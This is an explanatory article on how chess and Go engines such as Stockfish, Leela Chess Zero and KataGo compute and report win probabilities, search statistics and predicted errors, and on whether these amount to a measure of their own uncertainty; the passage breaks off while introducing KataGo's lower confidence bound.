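# Whether Chess Engines and Other Game-Playing AI Systems Estimate Their Own Uncertainty

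## What a game engine computes, and four things it could be unsure of

A game engine is a program that takes a position in a board game and returns a move, usually with a number for how good the position is. Strong engines exist for chess, Go, backgammon, Scrabble and Othello. A chess computer beat the human world champion in 1997, a Go program beat one of the strongest professionals in 2016, and players now routinely check their own games against engines. But an engine returns a move in every position, even when its evaluation is wrong, and the output can look much the same either way. If engines produced a sound estimate of their own uncertainty, a person could use it to decide when to follow the engine. Whether they do depends on what the uncertainty is about, and that depends on where the engine's number comes from.

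### Two kinds of search

Most strong engines have two parts, an evaluation and a search. The evaluation assigns a number to a position without looking ahead. The search explores possible continuations, evaluates the positions it reaches, and combines those numbers into a value for the current position. There are two main ways of combining them.

Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, uses alpha-beta search, which is based on the minimax rule. Under this rule, a position's value is the highest value among the positions one move ahead if it is the engine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives an example in which the engine has two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between positions worth 3 and 6 to the engine, and takes the 3. After the second, the search examines one reply and finds a position worth 2. It can skip the other replies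 because the second move is now worth at most 2, less than the 3 the engine can get from the first. Such cut-offs never change the answer, but they save a lot of work. Looking six turns ahead with ten moves per turn gives a million end positions, and alpha-beta needs to examine only about a thousand of them if it tries the best moves first.

Stockfish also skips moves using rules that are usually, but not always, right. The project's glossary, *General terms*, describes one called futility pruning. It drops quiet moves in positions that already look too poor, on the assumption that quiet moves seldom improve a position much. When that assumption is wrong, the search can miss an important move.

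The other method is Monte Carlo tree search. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and the open-source engines Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) for chess and KataGo for Go follow the same design. The search grows its tree through repeated passes called playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and follows moves down to a position not yet in the tree. A neural network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every position along the path. A move's visits are the playouts that went through it.

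At each step down the tree the search takes the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT, which Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* gives as

score = Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far after the move, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the network's prior, the probability it assigned to the move before any search. N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and N_total is the number of times it has visited the parent position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the paper that introduced KataGo, used 1.1. If the parent has had 100 visits, a move with Q = 0.20, P = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.29. A rival with Q = 0.10, P = 0.3 and 9 visits scores 0.10 + 0.33 = 0.43, so the next playout goes to the rival despite its lower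 average. As the rival gets more visits, its bonus (the second term) shrinks, and it keeps getting playouts only if its average rises. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

The bonus works as a rule for allocating playouts, which is all the search requires. It resembles a margin of error but isn't one, because it does not measure how much the evaluations behind a move disagree. It also shrinks roughly as 1/N, whereas the error of an average of independent measurements shrinks as 1/√N. A contributor to the chess-programming thread *MCTS with minmax backup operator?* called this departure from the older formula a kind of cheating on AlphaZero's part.

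*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper to cover chess, argued that a neural network's errors tend to cancel when the search averages over many positions, while minimax carries the biggest errors up to the root. For example, suppose ten moves are equally good and the evaluation of each is off by an independent random amount, typically 0.3 of a pawn. The best-looking move is then overrated by nearly half a pawn on average, and minimax passes that whole error up. The argument did not settle which search is better. Stockfish has since replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network but kept alpha-beta, and the Stockfish team, announcing version 19 in 2026, reports that it consistently takes first place in engine championships. Averaging can also respond slowly, since a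 search that finds a decisive tactic late may need thousands more visits before the average reflects it.

### What a win probability is a probability of

Chess, Go and Othello have no dice and no hidden information, so the rules determine the result of perfect play from any position. That result is a win, a draw or a loss in chess, and a win or a loss in Go under the rules most engines use. Databases called tablebases store this result for chess positions with few pieces left, so Haque (2021) could count Leela Chess Zero's wrong moves in such endgames. In backgammon and Scrabble, dice and unseen tiles leave a real chance of either result even between perfect players.

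A figure of 60% for Black in a Go position therefore describes either the engine's ignorance or the players' fallibility, not the position itself, and the way engines learn mixes the two. AlphaZero trains its network to predict the results of games it plays against itself. For positions the network doesn't distinguish, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average result. If Black went on to win two thirds of those games, the network's output settles near two thirds, whether Black had a theoretical win that the engine sometimes lost or the network was grouping won positions with lost ones.

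In August 2018, the Go player Bill Spight started a forum discussion titled *On the accuracy of winrates*. A contributor who writes as dfan pointed out there that an engine can give 50% in two very different kinds of position: an early one where anything could still happen, and one where a single capturing race will decide the game but the engine cannot work out who will win it. A person deciding whether to step in would want to know which kind it is, but cannot tell from the percentage alone.

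### Four questions

"How uncertain is the engine?" can mean any of these:

1. Who will win the game from here?
2. How far is the engine's evaluation from the truth?
3. Is the chosen move the best one?
4. Would more search change the choice?

An invented position shows how much the four answers can differ. The stones on a small Go board mirror each other left to right, and it is Black's turn. Black has exactly two winning moves, one on each side. After 1,000 playouts, an engine ranks the left-hand move first and gives Black a 62% chance of winning. After 2,000 it ranks the right-hand move first, and after 4,000 the left again. As a forecast of the winner, 62% leaves the result fairly open. Compared with perfect play, the evaluation is 38 points too low, because Black has a forced win. The chosen move is certainly a best one. More search is about as likely as not to change the choice, but the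 change wouldn't matter because both moves win. A rule that called in a human whenever the engine's top move kept changing would do so here for no benefit.

If an added stone breaks the symmetry, the right-hand move still wins, but White has a long refutation of the left-hand move that the search never examines. The engine now consistently prefers the left-hand move, after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 playouts, even though that move loses. Its forecast is still 62%, and the gap between that forecast and the result of perfect play is also unchanged.

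### Calibration, sampling error and systematic error

An engine's win probabilities are calibrated if players win about 80% of the positions in which it gives them an 80% chance, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration is measured over many positions and depends on who is playing. An engine can be calibrated for its own games but miscalibrated for games between amateurs, who often lose winning positions. A calibrated engine can also be uninformative. If Black wins half of all games, a program that gives Black a 50% chance in every position is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good positions from bad ones.

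An estimate can have two kinds of error. Sampling error comes from trying too few games or playouts, and it shrinks as their number grows. The average of N independent measurements with standard deviation s has a standard error of s/√N, a formula given in Bowdoin College's *Notes on Measurement Uncertainties and "Error Analysis"*. For a share of wins p in N games, this becomes √(p(1−p)/N). Systematic error comes from the engine's misjudgement, and more games or playouts of the same kind may not remove it.

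An old case from the *On the accuracy of winrates* thread shows the difference. Elf, a Facebook Go engine that KataGo had overtaken by 2020, gave one side a 4% chance of winning from a certain position. Users then had Elf's network play 50 games against itself from there, at 1,600 visits a move, and that side won 22% of them. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. But the gap doesn't measure Elf's usual accuracy, because the users picked the position for an evaluation that looked extreme and ran the match on another engine's search code.

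One contributor to Spight's thread considered using the number of playouts as N in the square-root formula, but rejected the idea because playouts are probably highly correlated. PUCT chooses each playout based on earlier ones, and the same network evaluates them all. If that network misreads a shape on the board, it may misread it in thousands of related positions, and the average then settles firmly on a wrong value. Spight wrote that the estimates "can be precise, but still wrong." The contributor on averaging also described a further difficulty in chess, where scores can stay nearly constant until the tree is large enough to contain some new tactic, and then jump by any amount. A long run of stable scores is therefore poor evidence that the value is right.

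Spight found signs of systematic error in a single game. He compared two Elf analyses of it, one with about twice as much search as the other, and treated the difference between their win rates at each move as the shorter search's error. If those errors were random noise, the difference should change sign on about half the moves, or about 68 times. After correcting for the median difference, he counted 50 changes, about three standard deviations fewer than expected. Something on the board was causing the shorter search to err in the same direction for many moves in a row. The comparison assumes that the longer search was more accurate, and it cannot detect errors the two searches shared.

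Different engines can also share errors. The Stockfish team trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from the Leela project. So when Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero agree about a position, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two engines with nothing in common.

### Does a win probability need a margin of error?

Spight wanted engines to give margins of error to help answer practical questions, such as whether Black is really ahead at 55%, whether a White move that raises Black's figure by 3 points was a mistake, and whether a move rated 1.2 points above another is better. He saw game reviewers treat half a point as meaningful and found that absurd. In another thread, *What is the result?*, he wrote that a move rated 10 points below the engine's first choice is pretty surely a mistake, but that there is little assurance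 of this for a move rated 2 points below. His own margin for Elf was 4 points, for positions near 50% with at least 4,000 playouts, and he called it an educated guess.

David Wu, KataGo's author, answered him in August 2019 in the forum thread *This 'n' that* (2019), where he posts as lightvector. An error is a distance from something, Wu wrote, so from what? He went through the candidates:

- Perfect play will not serve, because an estimate of 60% is then wrong by either 40 points or 60, and usually nobody can say which.
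- The engine's results against itself depend on incidental settings. Many engines randomise only their early moves in training games, so replaying from a late position could give the same winner every time.
- Results between human professionals would make the error far larger than 4 points, since professionals often lose games that an engine rates as won.
- The engine's own estimate some moves later is a possible standard, but someone has to choose how many moves. At the end of the game the figure is always 0% or 100%, and a short horizon captures mostly noise.
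- The estimate on the very next move is easy to check and says little about whether one move is better than another.

A stronger claim underlies the list, that a calibrated win probability already expresses the uncertainty about the result and leaves nothing for a second number to describe. If the engine gives 80%, the player wins in 80% of such cases, making the figure 20 points too low, and loses in the other 20%, making it 80 points too high. Wu compared this to a well-calibrated weather station that forecasts a 70% chance of rain, where the 70% expresses the station's uncertainty about whether it will rain. A better model might have given 80%, or 10%, because it used features of the sky that the station's model missed, but that would be a different forecast rather than a correction to a margin around the old one.

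The mathematics supports Wu. A result that is either 1 or 0, with probability p of being 1, has variance p(1−p), so p determines the spread. Being unsure of p itself doesn't change this, because a forecaster who thinks p is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8 should forecast 0.6. Another forum member, moha, had made the same point to Spight a year earlier, arguing that an engine with a win rate and an error term could combine them into one better win rate and would have no use for the remaining error.

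Spight was not persuaded. He replied, "The bot doesn't use the error term. We do," and accused moha of confusing a probability with an estimate of one. He did not explain the difference, but two coins can illustrate it. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has looked to see which. Each deserves a forecast of 50% for the next toss, and moha's folding is correct for both. But looking at the second coin would change its forecast to 0% or 100%, while looking at the first would leave its forecast at 50%. The spread drops out of the forecast, but it still indicates how much there is to gain by looking further. An engine looks further by searching more, and one reader of the thread suggested that a search could use the spread to send playouts where they would be most informative. KataGo's search later began giving more playouts to moves with more varied evaluations,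 so moha was wrong to think an engine could do nothing with the spread.

Wu and Spight were mostly answering different questions. Wu's argument is about who will win, and it succeeds if the probabilities are calibrated for the players at the board. Spight was asking how far the evaluation is from the truth and whether a given move was a mistake, and he often looked for evidence in whether the figures changed with longer search. Wu allowed that there is "plenty more" to say about error once someone names a comparison, but he thought the choice of comparison depended partly on psychology and on what users want. That is fair, though it still doesn't give Spight's reviewers an estimate of the error.

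That number would have to reflect how the engine's errors on the two moves are related. Wu remarks that two moves may lead to nearly the same continuations, in which case the errors are nearly the same and mostly cancel when one rating is subtracted from the other. Suppose the engine rates two moves at 60% and 58%, each with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, and a lead of 2 means little. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is just under 1 point, and the same lead is fairly good evidence that the first move is better. Each move's own margin of error is the same in both cases, so reporting the two margins separately would not show which case applies.

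## What chess engines report: win, draw and loss probabilities

Chess engines report no margin of error for a move or for the difference between two moves. Their output follows a text protocol, the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), which lets any engine work with any program that displays a board. During a search, the engine sends lines of named fields. The *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2006) calls for a final line of statistics just before the engine sends its move.

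### The fields in an engine's output

These are the fields that could bear on uncertainty:

| Field | What it gives | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The evaluation after search, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) | Who will win |
| Win/draw/loss (optional) | Three probabilities, in thousandths | Who will win |
| Mate or tablebase score | A forced win or loss that the search has found | Who will win, how far the evaluation is from the truth, and whether the move is best |
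| Depth, nodes, time | How far ahead the engine looked, how many positions it searched, and for how long | Roughly, whether more search would change the move |
| Bound flag | A sign that the score is only a minimum or a maximum | Roughly, whether more search would change the move |
| Main line | The moves the engine expects from both sides | Nothing directly, though a person can check the moves |
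| Alternative lines (optional) | The next-best moves, each with its own score | Roughly, whether the chosen move is best |

A mate score is the closest the output comes to certainty. The engine has found a forced checkmate, so the evaluation is exact and the move wins, provided the player can follow it up. According to Stockfish, its main line has run all the way to the mate since version 17, so a person can play through it. Tablebase wins are similar. According to Stockfish's FAQ, their scores count down from 200 pawns, so 199.50 means a forced route to a won tablebase position 50 plies away (a ply is one move by one player).

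In all other positions, no field measures how accurate the evaluation is. Depth is a poor substitute because Stockfish prunes so much. The FAQ estimates that version 15.1, from 2022, considered about 1.5 moves per ply at depth 50, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. It could therefore miss a short mate until it reached a high depth.

The bound flags mark an unfinished search, not a margin of error. Stockfish begins each new depth with a guess at the range in which the score will fall. If the score comes out below that range, Stockfish has only an upper bound and must search again with a wider range. In an example from Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the search reaches its limit of 1,000 positions at this point and reports an upper bound of 0.54 pawns. The previous depth had given 0.57, so the score was falling when the search stopped. The drop is a reason to search longer, but it doesn't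 show whether either number was accurate.

Alternative lines show how close the second-best move is to the best, but not how reliable that gap is. The FAQ recommends requesting only one line, because searching for others takes time away from finding the best move and weakens play.

The same documentation shows how much a score can change without warning. In a depth-5 search of the opening position, which examined 174 positions, Stockfish gave a score of 0.58 and a 14% chance of winning. A longer search of the same position had reached a score of 0.38 by depth 12. Earlier in the depth-5 search, a score of 0.46 had corresponded to a win probability of only 8.2%, so the longer search's win probability would have been lower still. Apart from the small number of positions searched, nothing in the depth-5 output indicated that the 14% was unreliable. Stockfish tracks how often its preferred move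 changes, to decide how long to search, but leaves this out of its output.

The latest releases have not changed much in how engines report these probabilities. The highlights of Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, include no change to the score or the probabilities. The new version does print a critical error and quit if it receives an invalid position. Leela Chess Zero's *github LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.32.1* lists a new way of calculating the draw probability on some hardware, which avoids numbers too small for the computer to represent.

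### How Stockfish turns a score into probabilities

The 2006 protocol has no field for win, draw and loss probabilities. Engine programmers later settled on one informally, and Stockfish added it in July 2020. It is now off by default. Stockfish's source code computes the probability of a win as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − x) / b))

where x is the evaluation after search, in the engine's internal units. This is a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. The midpoint a is the evaluation at which the engine wins half its games, and the spread b sets how gradually the curve rises. The probability of a loss comes from the same formula with −x in place of x, and whatever remains is the probability of a draw.

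Both a and b depend on the material left on the board. Stockfish counts 1 for each pawn, 3 for each knight or bishop, 5 for each rook and 9 for each queen, and adds up both sides, so the starting position has 78. The win, draw and loss probabilities depend only on the evaluation and this count.

The developers fit the curve to games between slightly different versions of Stockfish on Fishtest, the project's testing system. Each player gets one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move. Stockfish's fitting scripts record a few facts about each position, including its score, its material and the result of the game, and count how often each combination occurs. They then find the values of a and b that best match the counts. The fit of 1 September 2026, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used 109,147,283 positions from 2,046,412 games. About half of the positions came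 from drawn games.

With 58 points of material, which is a full board without the queens and one pawn each, the fit gives a = 304 and b = 60.6 (the developers' log rounds b to 61). Some cases:

- At x = 0, exp(304/60.6) is about 151, so each side has a 1 in 152 chance of winning, or 0.7%. The remaining 98.7% is the chance of a draw.
- At x = 152, half a pawn on the displayed scale, exp(152/60.6) is about 12.3. The chance of winning is 1/13.3, or 7.5%, the chance of a draw is 92.4%, and the chance of losing is about 0.05%.
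- At x = 304, the side that is ahead wins half the time and draws nearly all the rest.
- At x = 608, it wins 99.3% of the time.

The displayed score comes from the same curve. Stockfish shows x/a, so +1.00 always means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, regardless of what a pawn is worth. Before this convention, the score that corresponded to a 50% chance shifted as the engine changed. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), it rose from 1.13 pawns in June 2020 to 1.67 in July 2022.

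The convention needs regular refits to hold. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) records a small refit in January 2026, which moved the parameter *a* from 377 to 385. The September refit lowered it to 304. A position that Stockfish had shown as +0.78 became roughly +1.00, although neither the search nor the evaluation had changed. Anyone who bases a rule on the displayed score, such as checking every position within half a pawn of equality, should note which version produced it.

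The displayed score is already partly adjusted for material, so the amount of material left affects the probabilities less than one might expect. Under the September coefficients, a displayed score of +0.50 means a 12% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board and a 6% chance with 17 points of material left.

### What the curve leaves out

Stockfish gives two positions with the same score and material the same three probabilities, even if one is much less clear than the other. Suppose 10% of the positions it scores at 0.00 are so sharp that only 90% of games from them end in a draw, compared with 99.7% from the rest. Stockfish displays the average, 98.7%, for all of them. The probabilities could therefore be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify the sharp positions.

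When the feature first appeared, several programmers objected to it in the forum thread *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output* (2020). Andrew Grant called the figures "purely cosmetic, and almost condescending to the user." A contributor called syzygy agreed and wrote that anyone who wanted real win rates should run a long match and count the results. Michel pointed out, as Wu had for Go engines, that results from a single position may depend on how the games are varied.

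Michel also gave the best account of what the figures mean. The programmer chooses some characteristics of a position, such as its score and the phase of the game. The win probability is the chance that a random position with those characteristics, drawn from a fixed collection of games, came from a game that was won. It therefore describes a class of positions, and the class depends on which characteristics the programmer chose. Michel asked of this choice, "Where do you stop?" Grant was therefore right that the three figures add no information to the score and the material, but they put the score in a form that someone can check against results.

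One user reported that Stockfish gave an 11% chance of winning with only the two kings left on the board, where neither side can win. The model at that time used only the score and the move number, and syzygy explained that Stockfish had won and lost many test games after reaching a score of 0.00 late in the game. Pio objected that the move number is a poor guide to a position and suggested using the remaining material, among other things. The developers had adopted a fit based on material by March 2025, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025) shows.

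This reduced the problem with bare kings but did not remove it. The fit uses only positions with at least 17 points of material. Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model* explains that including positions with less material made the fit less accurate for those with more. Stockfish applies the 17-point curve to all positions below 17 points, so at a score of zero the September 2026 coefficients still give each bare king a 0.4% chance of winning.

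The argument about adjudication began when a user, kinderchocolate, plotted the curve and found that it levelled off later than the Fishtest data did. Another user, Alayan, answered that Fishtest stopped games early and gave the leading side the win once the score had stayed at 4 pawns for a few plies, even though some of those games would have ended in a draw. Alayan added that kinderchocolate had confused internal units with centipawns. Kinderchocolate rejected the explanation, but a third user, Louis Zulli, also traced the mismatch to the units and posted a corrected graph.

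The original complaint fails because of the mistake about units, but the point about adjudication is still valid. If the engine overrates a position that the defender can hold, and the game is stopped there, the data record a win and the error becomes part of the fit. Nobody in the thread estimated how often this happens, and no correction for it appears in the log of the September 2026 fit. Comparison with tablebases avoids the problem, but only for positions with few pieces.

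The curve may also be less accurate near its ends. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020), which introduced the first model, reported that the model matched the data closely, especially for win probabilities between 5% and 95%. Most roughly level positions now have win probabilities below 5%. An error of half a percentage point would matter little at 50%, but at x = 0 it would nearly double the chance of a win or remove most of it.

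Alayan's main objection was that people forget which conditions the percentages apply to, since two humans playing blitz never had the 95% chance of winning that Stockfish might report for their position. The chess site Lichess uses a much flatter curve, quoted in the forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* For an evaluation of +2.00, its formula gives 68%, whereas Stockfish's curve gives over 99%.

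### Leela Chess Zero's separate predictions

Leela Chess Zero's network estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss without deriving them from a score. It has three outputs, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities that sum to one, as Leela Chess Zero's *Neural network topology* describes. The search averages each probability over its playouts. Until 2019 the network gave only a single number, in which a draw counted as half a win.

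With three outputs, the network can distinguish between positions that have the same expected score. For example, a position with a 40% chance of a win, 20% of a draw and 40% of a loss has an expected score of 50%, as does one with chances of 5%, 90% and 5%. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* includes a sample line with a 39.5% chance of winning and a 28.1% chance of losing. Stockfish's curve cannot produce that combination, because when its chance of winning is 39.5%, its chance of losing is below 0.1%.

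The Leela project illustrates the difference with two games from the 2020 final of TCEC, a computer chess championship. In game 53, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 on every move from move 22, while Leela estimated the probability of a draw at below 50% until move 50, with solid winning chances for both sides. In game 71, Leela rated the position a dead draw from early on. Both games ended in draws. That result is consistent with Leela's estimate for game 71, but it doesn't show which engine's estimate was better in game 53, because draws are still common when their probability is, for example, 40%. Both games were played before Stockfish had a neural network.

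Leela's output is more useful than Stockfish's to a person deciding whether to step in, because it shows which positions are likely to end decisively. It doesn't show why, so the ambiguity that dfan described in Go remains: a 45% chance of winning for each side may mean that either side could win, or that one side has a forced win the network hasn't found. If the network evaluates the position incorrectly, all three probabilities are wrong, and nothing else in the output indicates the error. Only an experimental version of Leela also outputs a predicted error.

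Leela's VerboseMoveStats option also prints statistics for each legal move. These include the quantities in the PUCT formula, the average draw probability, the network's first evaluation of the position after the move, and a prediction of how many moves the game has left. Version 0.25 added the output that makes this last prediction, partly to stop the engine from shuffling its pieces in won positions (Leela Chess Zero, *Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020).

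These numbers give some idea of how the search reached its choice. Suppose the network gave a move a prior of 3% and a first evaluation of −0.10, but after 5,000 visits the move's average evaluation is +0.25. The network's initial output was probably inaccurate for this position, and may be inaccurate for neighbouring positions too. If two moves have almost the same number of visits, more search could easily reverse their order.

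A lopsided visit count is harder to interpret. If one move has 95,000 visits and another has 40, the second may be bad, or the network may have rated it too low at first and the search never gave it enough playouts to correct the error. In that case, its average rests on 40 evaluations, all from the network that underrated it.

### Adjusting the probabilities to the players

Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes settings that address Alayan's objection about conditions by adapting the probabilities to the players' Elo ratings. Elo is the usual rating system in chess, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. The WDLCalibrationElo setting uses a rating to estimate how accurately the players move. Weaker players make more mistakes, so Leela lowers the chance of a draw and raises the chances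 of a decisive result. The Contempt setting uses the difference between the two ratings to shift the probabilities towards the stronger player.

The ratings assume fast games, and the project suggests adding 50 points for each doubling of the thinking time. If a White player rated 2100 faces a Black player rated 1900 with four times the thinking time, the user would enter 2200 for the first setting (White's rating plus 100) and 200 for the second (the difference between the players' ratings). Leela also needs the draw rate that its current network predicts from the starting position, which was about 58% for the strong networks of 2023. A new score type follows Stockfish's convention that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning, so users can compare the two engines' scores directly.

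Stockfish has no such adjustment. It can weaken its own play to a chosen rating, but the curve behind its probabilities stays the same.

Leela's settings change which players' games the forecast describes, but not how the engine judges the position. The announcement includes advice for several uses but does not compare the adjusted probabilities with the results of human games. It also warns that the search still runs at full strength and will find combinations beyond the players' ability. So if White's only winning move is a sacrifice that takes ten accurate moves to justify, Leela can rate the position as close to won even when the forecast is for two club players who would never consider the move.

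## What Go engines report: predicted error and confidence bounds

The Go engine KataGo reports several numbers that chess engines don't. One estimates how far its neural network's evaluation is likely to be from the result of later search. Another is a lower confidence bound for each move, which is the move's estimated value minus a multiple of its estimated standard error.

### The fields in KataGo's answer

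KataGo's documentation lists the fields that the engine sends to programs for reviewing games. These bear on uncertainty:

| Field | What it gives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| winrate | The chance of winning after the move | Search |
| lcb | A lower confidence bound on that chance | Search |
| visits, weight | The number of playouts through the move, and their total weight after KataGo discounts uncertain ones | Search |
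| scoreStdev | The standard deviation of the final score, in points | Search |
| ownershipStdev (optional) | For each point on the board, how much the predictions of its final owner vary | Search |
| rawStWrError, rawStScoreError | The predicted short-term error in the win rate and in the score | Network alone |
| rawVarTimeLeft | Roughly how long the result will stay open | Network alone |

The standard deviation of the score describes the spread of possible final scores, not the accuracy of the evaluation. The documentation also warns that the figure is "significantly biased high" because of the way the search works. In its sample answer, one side wins by 10.4 points on average after KataGo's preferred move, with a standard deviation of 24.0. If final scores followed a normal distribution with those values, that side would win 67% of the time, but the reported win rate is 87%, which would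 fit a standard deviation of about 9. Scores in Go need not follow a normal distribution, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, the field is only useful for comparing one move or position with another, as the documentation suggests.

The spread of predicted ownership is more helpful to a person, because it shows where on the board the search's predictions disagree. KataGo predicts the owner of each point on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the average for a corner is 0. If half the positions in the search give it +0.9 and the other half −0.9, the standard deviation is 0.9, and who owns the corner depends on moves the search is still comparing. If every position gives it 0, the standard deviation is 0. But a group the network misjudges in the same way in every position also has a standard deviation near 0.

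The rawVarTimeLeft field helps distinguish dfan's two kinds of 50% position. The network's estimate of the time left should be large in an open early position and small in a decisive capturing race, where the winner is unclear but will soon be known. The field has no particular units, so a user has to learn from experience what counts as small.

The predicted errors apply to the network's evaluation of the submitted position before any search, so they do not shrink as the search continues. To get a predicted error for a particular move, the user has to submit the position after that move. Dividing a move's weight by its visits gives a rougher indication, since the average weight is lower when the network predicted larger errors in the positions searched after that move. A second network, which imitates human players of a chosen rank, produces its own predicted errors.

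KataGo has added little to these fields since early 2025. According to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), version 1.16.0 of April 2025 added playSelectionValue, a measure of the engine's tendency to choose each move. Nearly equal values for two moves mean the choice between them was close. Version 1.16.5 of May 2026 added the probability that the game ends without a result, which can happen under Japanese-style rules. docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, the source code of a wrapper for the engine, lists both fields but no new measure of error. Since version 1.16.0, KataGo's training data has also included the value after each move it searches, so future networks might learn to predict the value of every move without search.

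KataGo moved to a transformer design in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreads in complicated fights at the same number of playouts. The published tests of predicted error are from 2021 and used earlier networks.

### How the network learns to predict its error

Of the standards for measuring error that Wu went through in his 2019 answer to Spight, KataGo adopted one two years later: the engine's own estimate some moves on, with a horizon of about six turns. KataGo's description of its methods gives the procedure:

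1. KataGo plays games against itself and records the value that its search gives on every turn.
2. For the position on turn t, it averages the search values from that turn onwards, with weights that fall by a sixth each turn: target = (1 − λ) × [V(t) + λV(t+1) + λ²V(t+2) + …], where λ is about 5/6 on a full-size board.
3. One output of the network learns to predict this average from the position alone. This is the short-term value.
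4. Another output learns to predict the squared difference between the short-term value and the average.

The current turn has a sixth of the weight, and the first six turns together have about two thirds. The horizon is shorter on smaller boards. Another pair of outputs does the same for the score.

For example, suppose the short-term value for Black is 60%. The search gives 62% on the current turn and 60% on the next. Then a fight goes badly for Black, and the search gives 40% on every later turn. The weighted average is 0.167 × 62 + 0.139 × 60 + 0.694 × 40, or 46.4%. This is 13.6 percentage points below the short-term value of 60%, so the error output should have been 0.136², or 0.018.

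The network's only input is the position, so it cannot predict that a particular fight will go badly, but it can learn how large the squared difference usually is in similar positions. KataGo trains the error output with a loss that limits the influence of extreme cases, so the output may be somewhat too low where large errors are rare. The training also prevents step 4 from altering the short-term value, because the network could otherwise improve its error predictions by making its values worse in a predictable way.

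KataGo's developers looked through positions by hand and were satisfied with the predictions. The predicted error stays small in quiet play, including openings with many reasonable moves. It rises when a fight breaks out and drops once the fight is over. This observation is informal, but it fits the training target, since a few turns of search change the evaluation most during unfinished fights.

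This procedure measures the network's error against later searches by the same program, using the same network, not against the true value of the position. Suppose White has a winning reply that the search never examines. In KataGo's games against itself, neither side finds the reply, so the search values over the next turns stay close to the network's prediction and the error recorded in the training data is small. The network then learns to predict a small error in the kind of position where the program is consistently wrong. The recorded error can also be too large, because a mistake during the next few turns produces a large difference even if the original evaluation was right.

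The same documentation shows such blind spots in three positions, where an older KataGo network gave the correct move a prior of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. With c = 1.1 in the PUCT formula, an unvisited move with a prior of 0.008% has an exploration bonus of only about 0.009 after 10,000 visits to the position, so the search could easily never try it. If a user plays the move on the board, KataGo may then recognise that it is good, and an experimental option from October 2025 makes the search much more likely to find it when the user steps back to the earlier position. However, the user has to suspect the move before playing it, and a low predicted error gives no reason to suspect it.

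### How the search uses the prediction

Since version 1.9.0, released in June 2021, KataGo has given each playout a weight that falls as the network's predicted error rises. An uncertain playout counts as less than one playout, and a very certain one counts as more. The weights affect the average value of a move and the visit counts in the exploration formula. A small minimum error prevents any single playout from getting an enormous weight.

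Suppose two playouts go through a move. One returns a win probability of 70% with a predicted error of 5 percentage points, and the other returns 40% with a predicted error of 15. The plain average is 55%. If weights are inversely proportional to predicted error, the first playout counts three times as much as the second, and the average becomes 62.5%. This method assumes that the network's errors are larger where it predicts larger errors. If the first evaluation is wrong despite its low predicted error, the weighting makes the average worse.

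Version 1.9.0 also changed how much the search explores. KataGo now tracks how much the playouts through each position vary, and multiplies the constant c in the PUCT formula by roughly their standard deviation. If every difference in value between moves were twice as large, c would have to be twice as large for the search to behave the same way. With a fixed c, the search therefore explores too little where values differ widely and too much where they are nearly equal. Unlike the weighting, which uses the network's prediction, this change uses the observed spread of playouts.

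Together the two changes made KataGo about 75 Elo stronger than the previous release, an expected score of about 61% against it. Some of that gain came from the previous release's poorly chosen c. Against the same release with the best constant c, the gain was about 50 Elo, or a score of 57%. The project does not report how much each change contributed.

KataGo also uses the predicted error to train a second set of move priors, included in its networks since June 2023. The networks learn these "optimistic" priors mainly from positions where the next few turns went surprisingly well for the player to move. To measure surprise, KataGo divides the difference between the short-term result and the prediction by the square root of the predicted squared error. A result 10 points better than predicted is a surprise if the predicted error was 4 points, but not if it was 12. Searching with the optimistic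 priors gained 40 to 90 Elo, depending on other settings.

These gains are good evidence that the predicted error is related to the actual error, because weights unrelated to the actual errors would only add noise to the averages. But they are weak evidence that the predictions have the right size. If every predicted error doubled, the relative weights of the playouts would hardly change, and neither would the averages. The Elo results therefore don't show whether a person can read a predicted error of 5 points as "probably within 5 points".

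### The lower confidence bound

The lower confidence bound has a different origin. It came from Leela Zero, an earlier open-source Go engine, which introduced it in 2019 as a way of choosing the final move. In its simplest form the bound is

LCB = Q − k × s / √N

where Q is the average value of the move's playouts, s their standard deviation and N their number. KataGo's default settings use k = 5, and N takes account of the playouts' weights.

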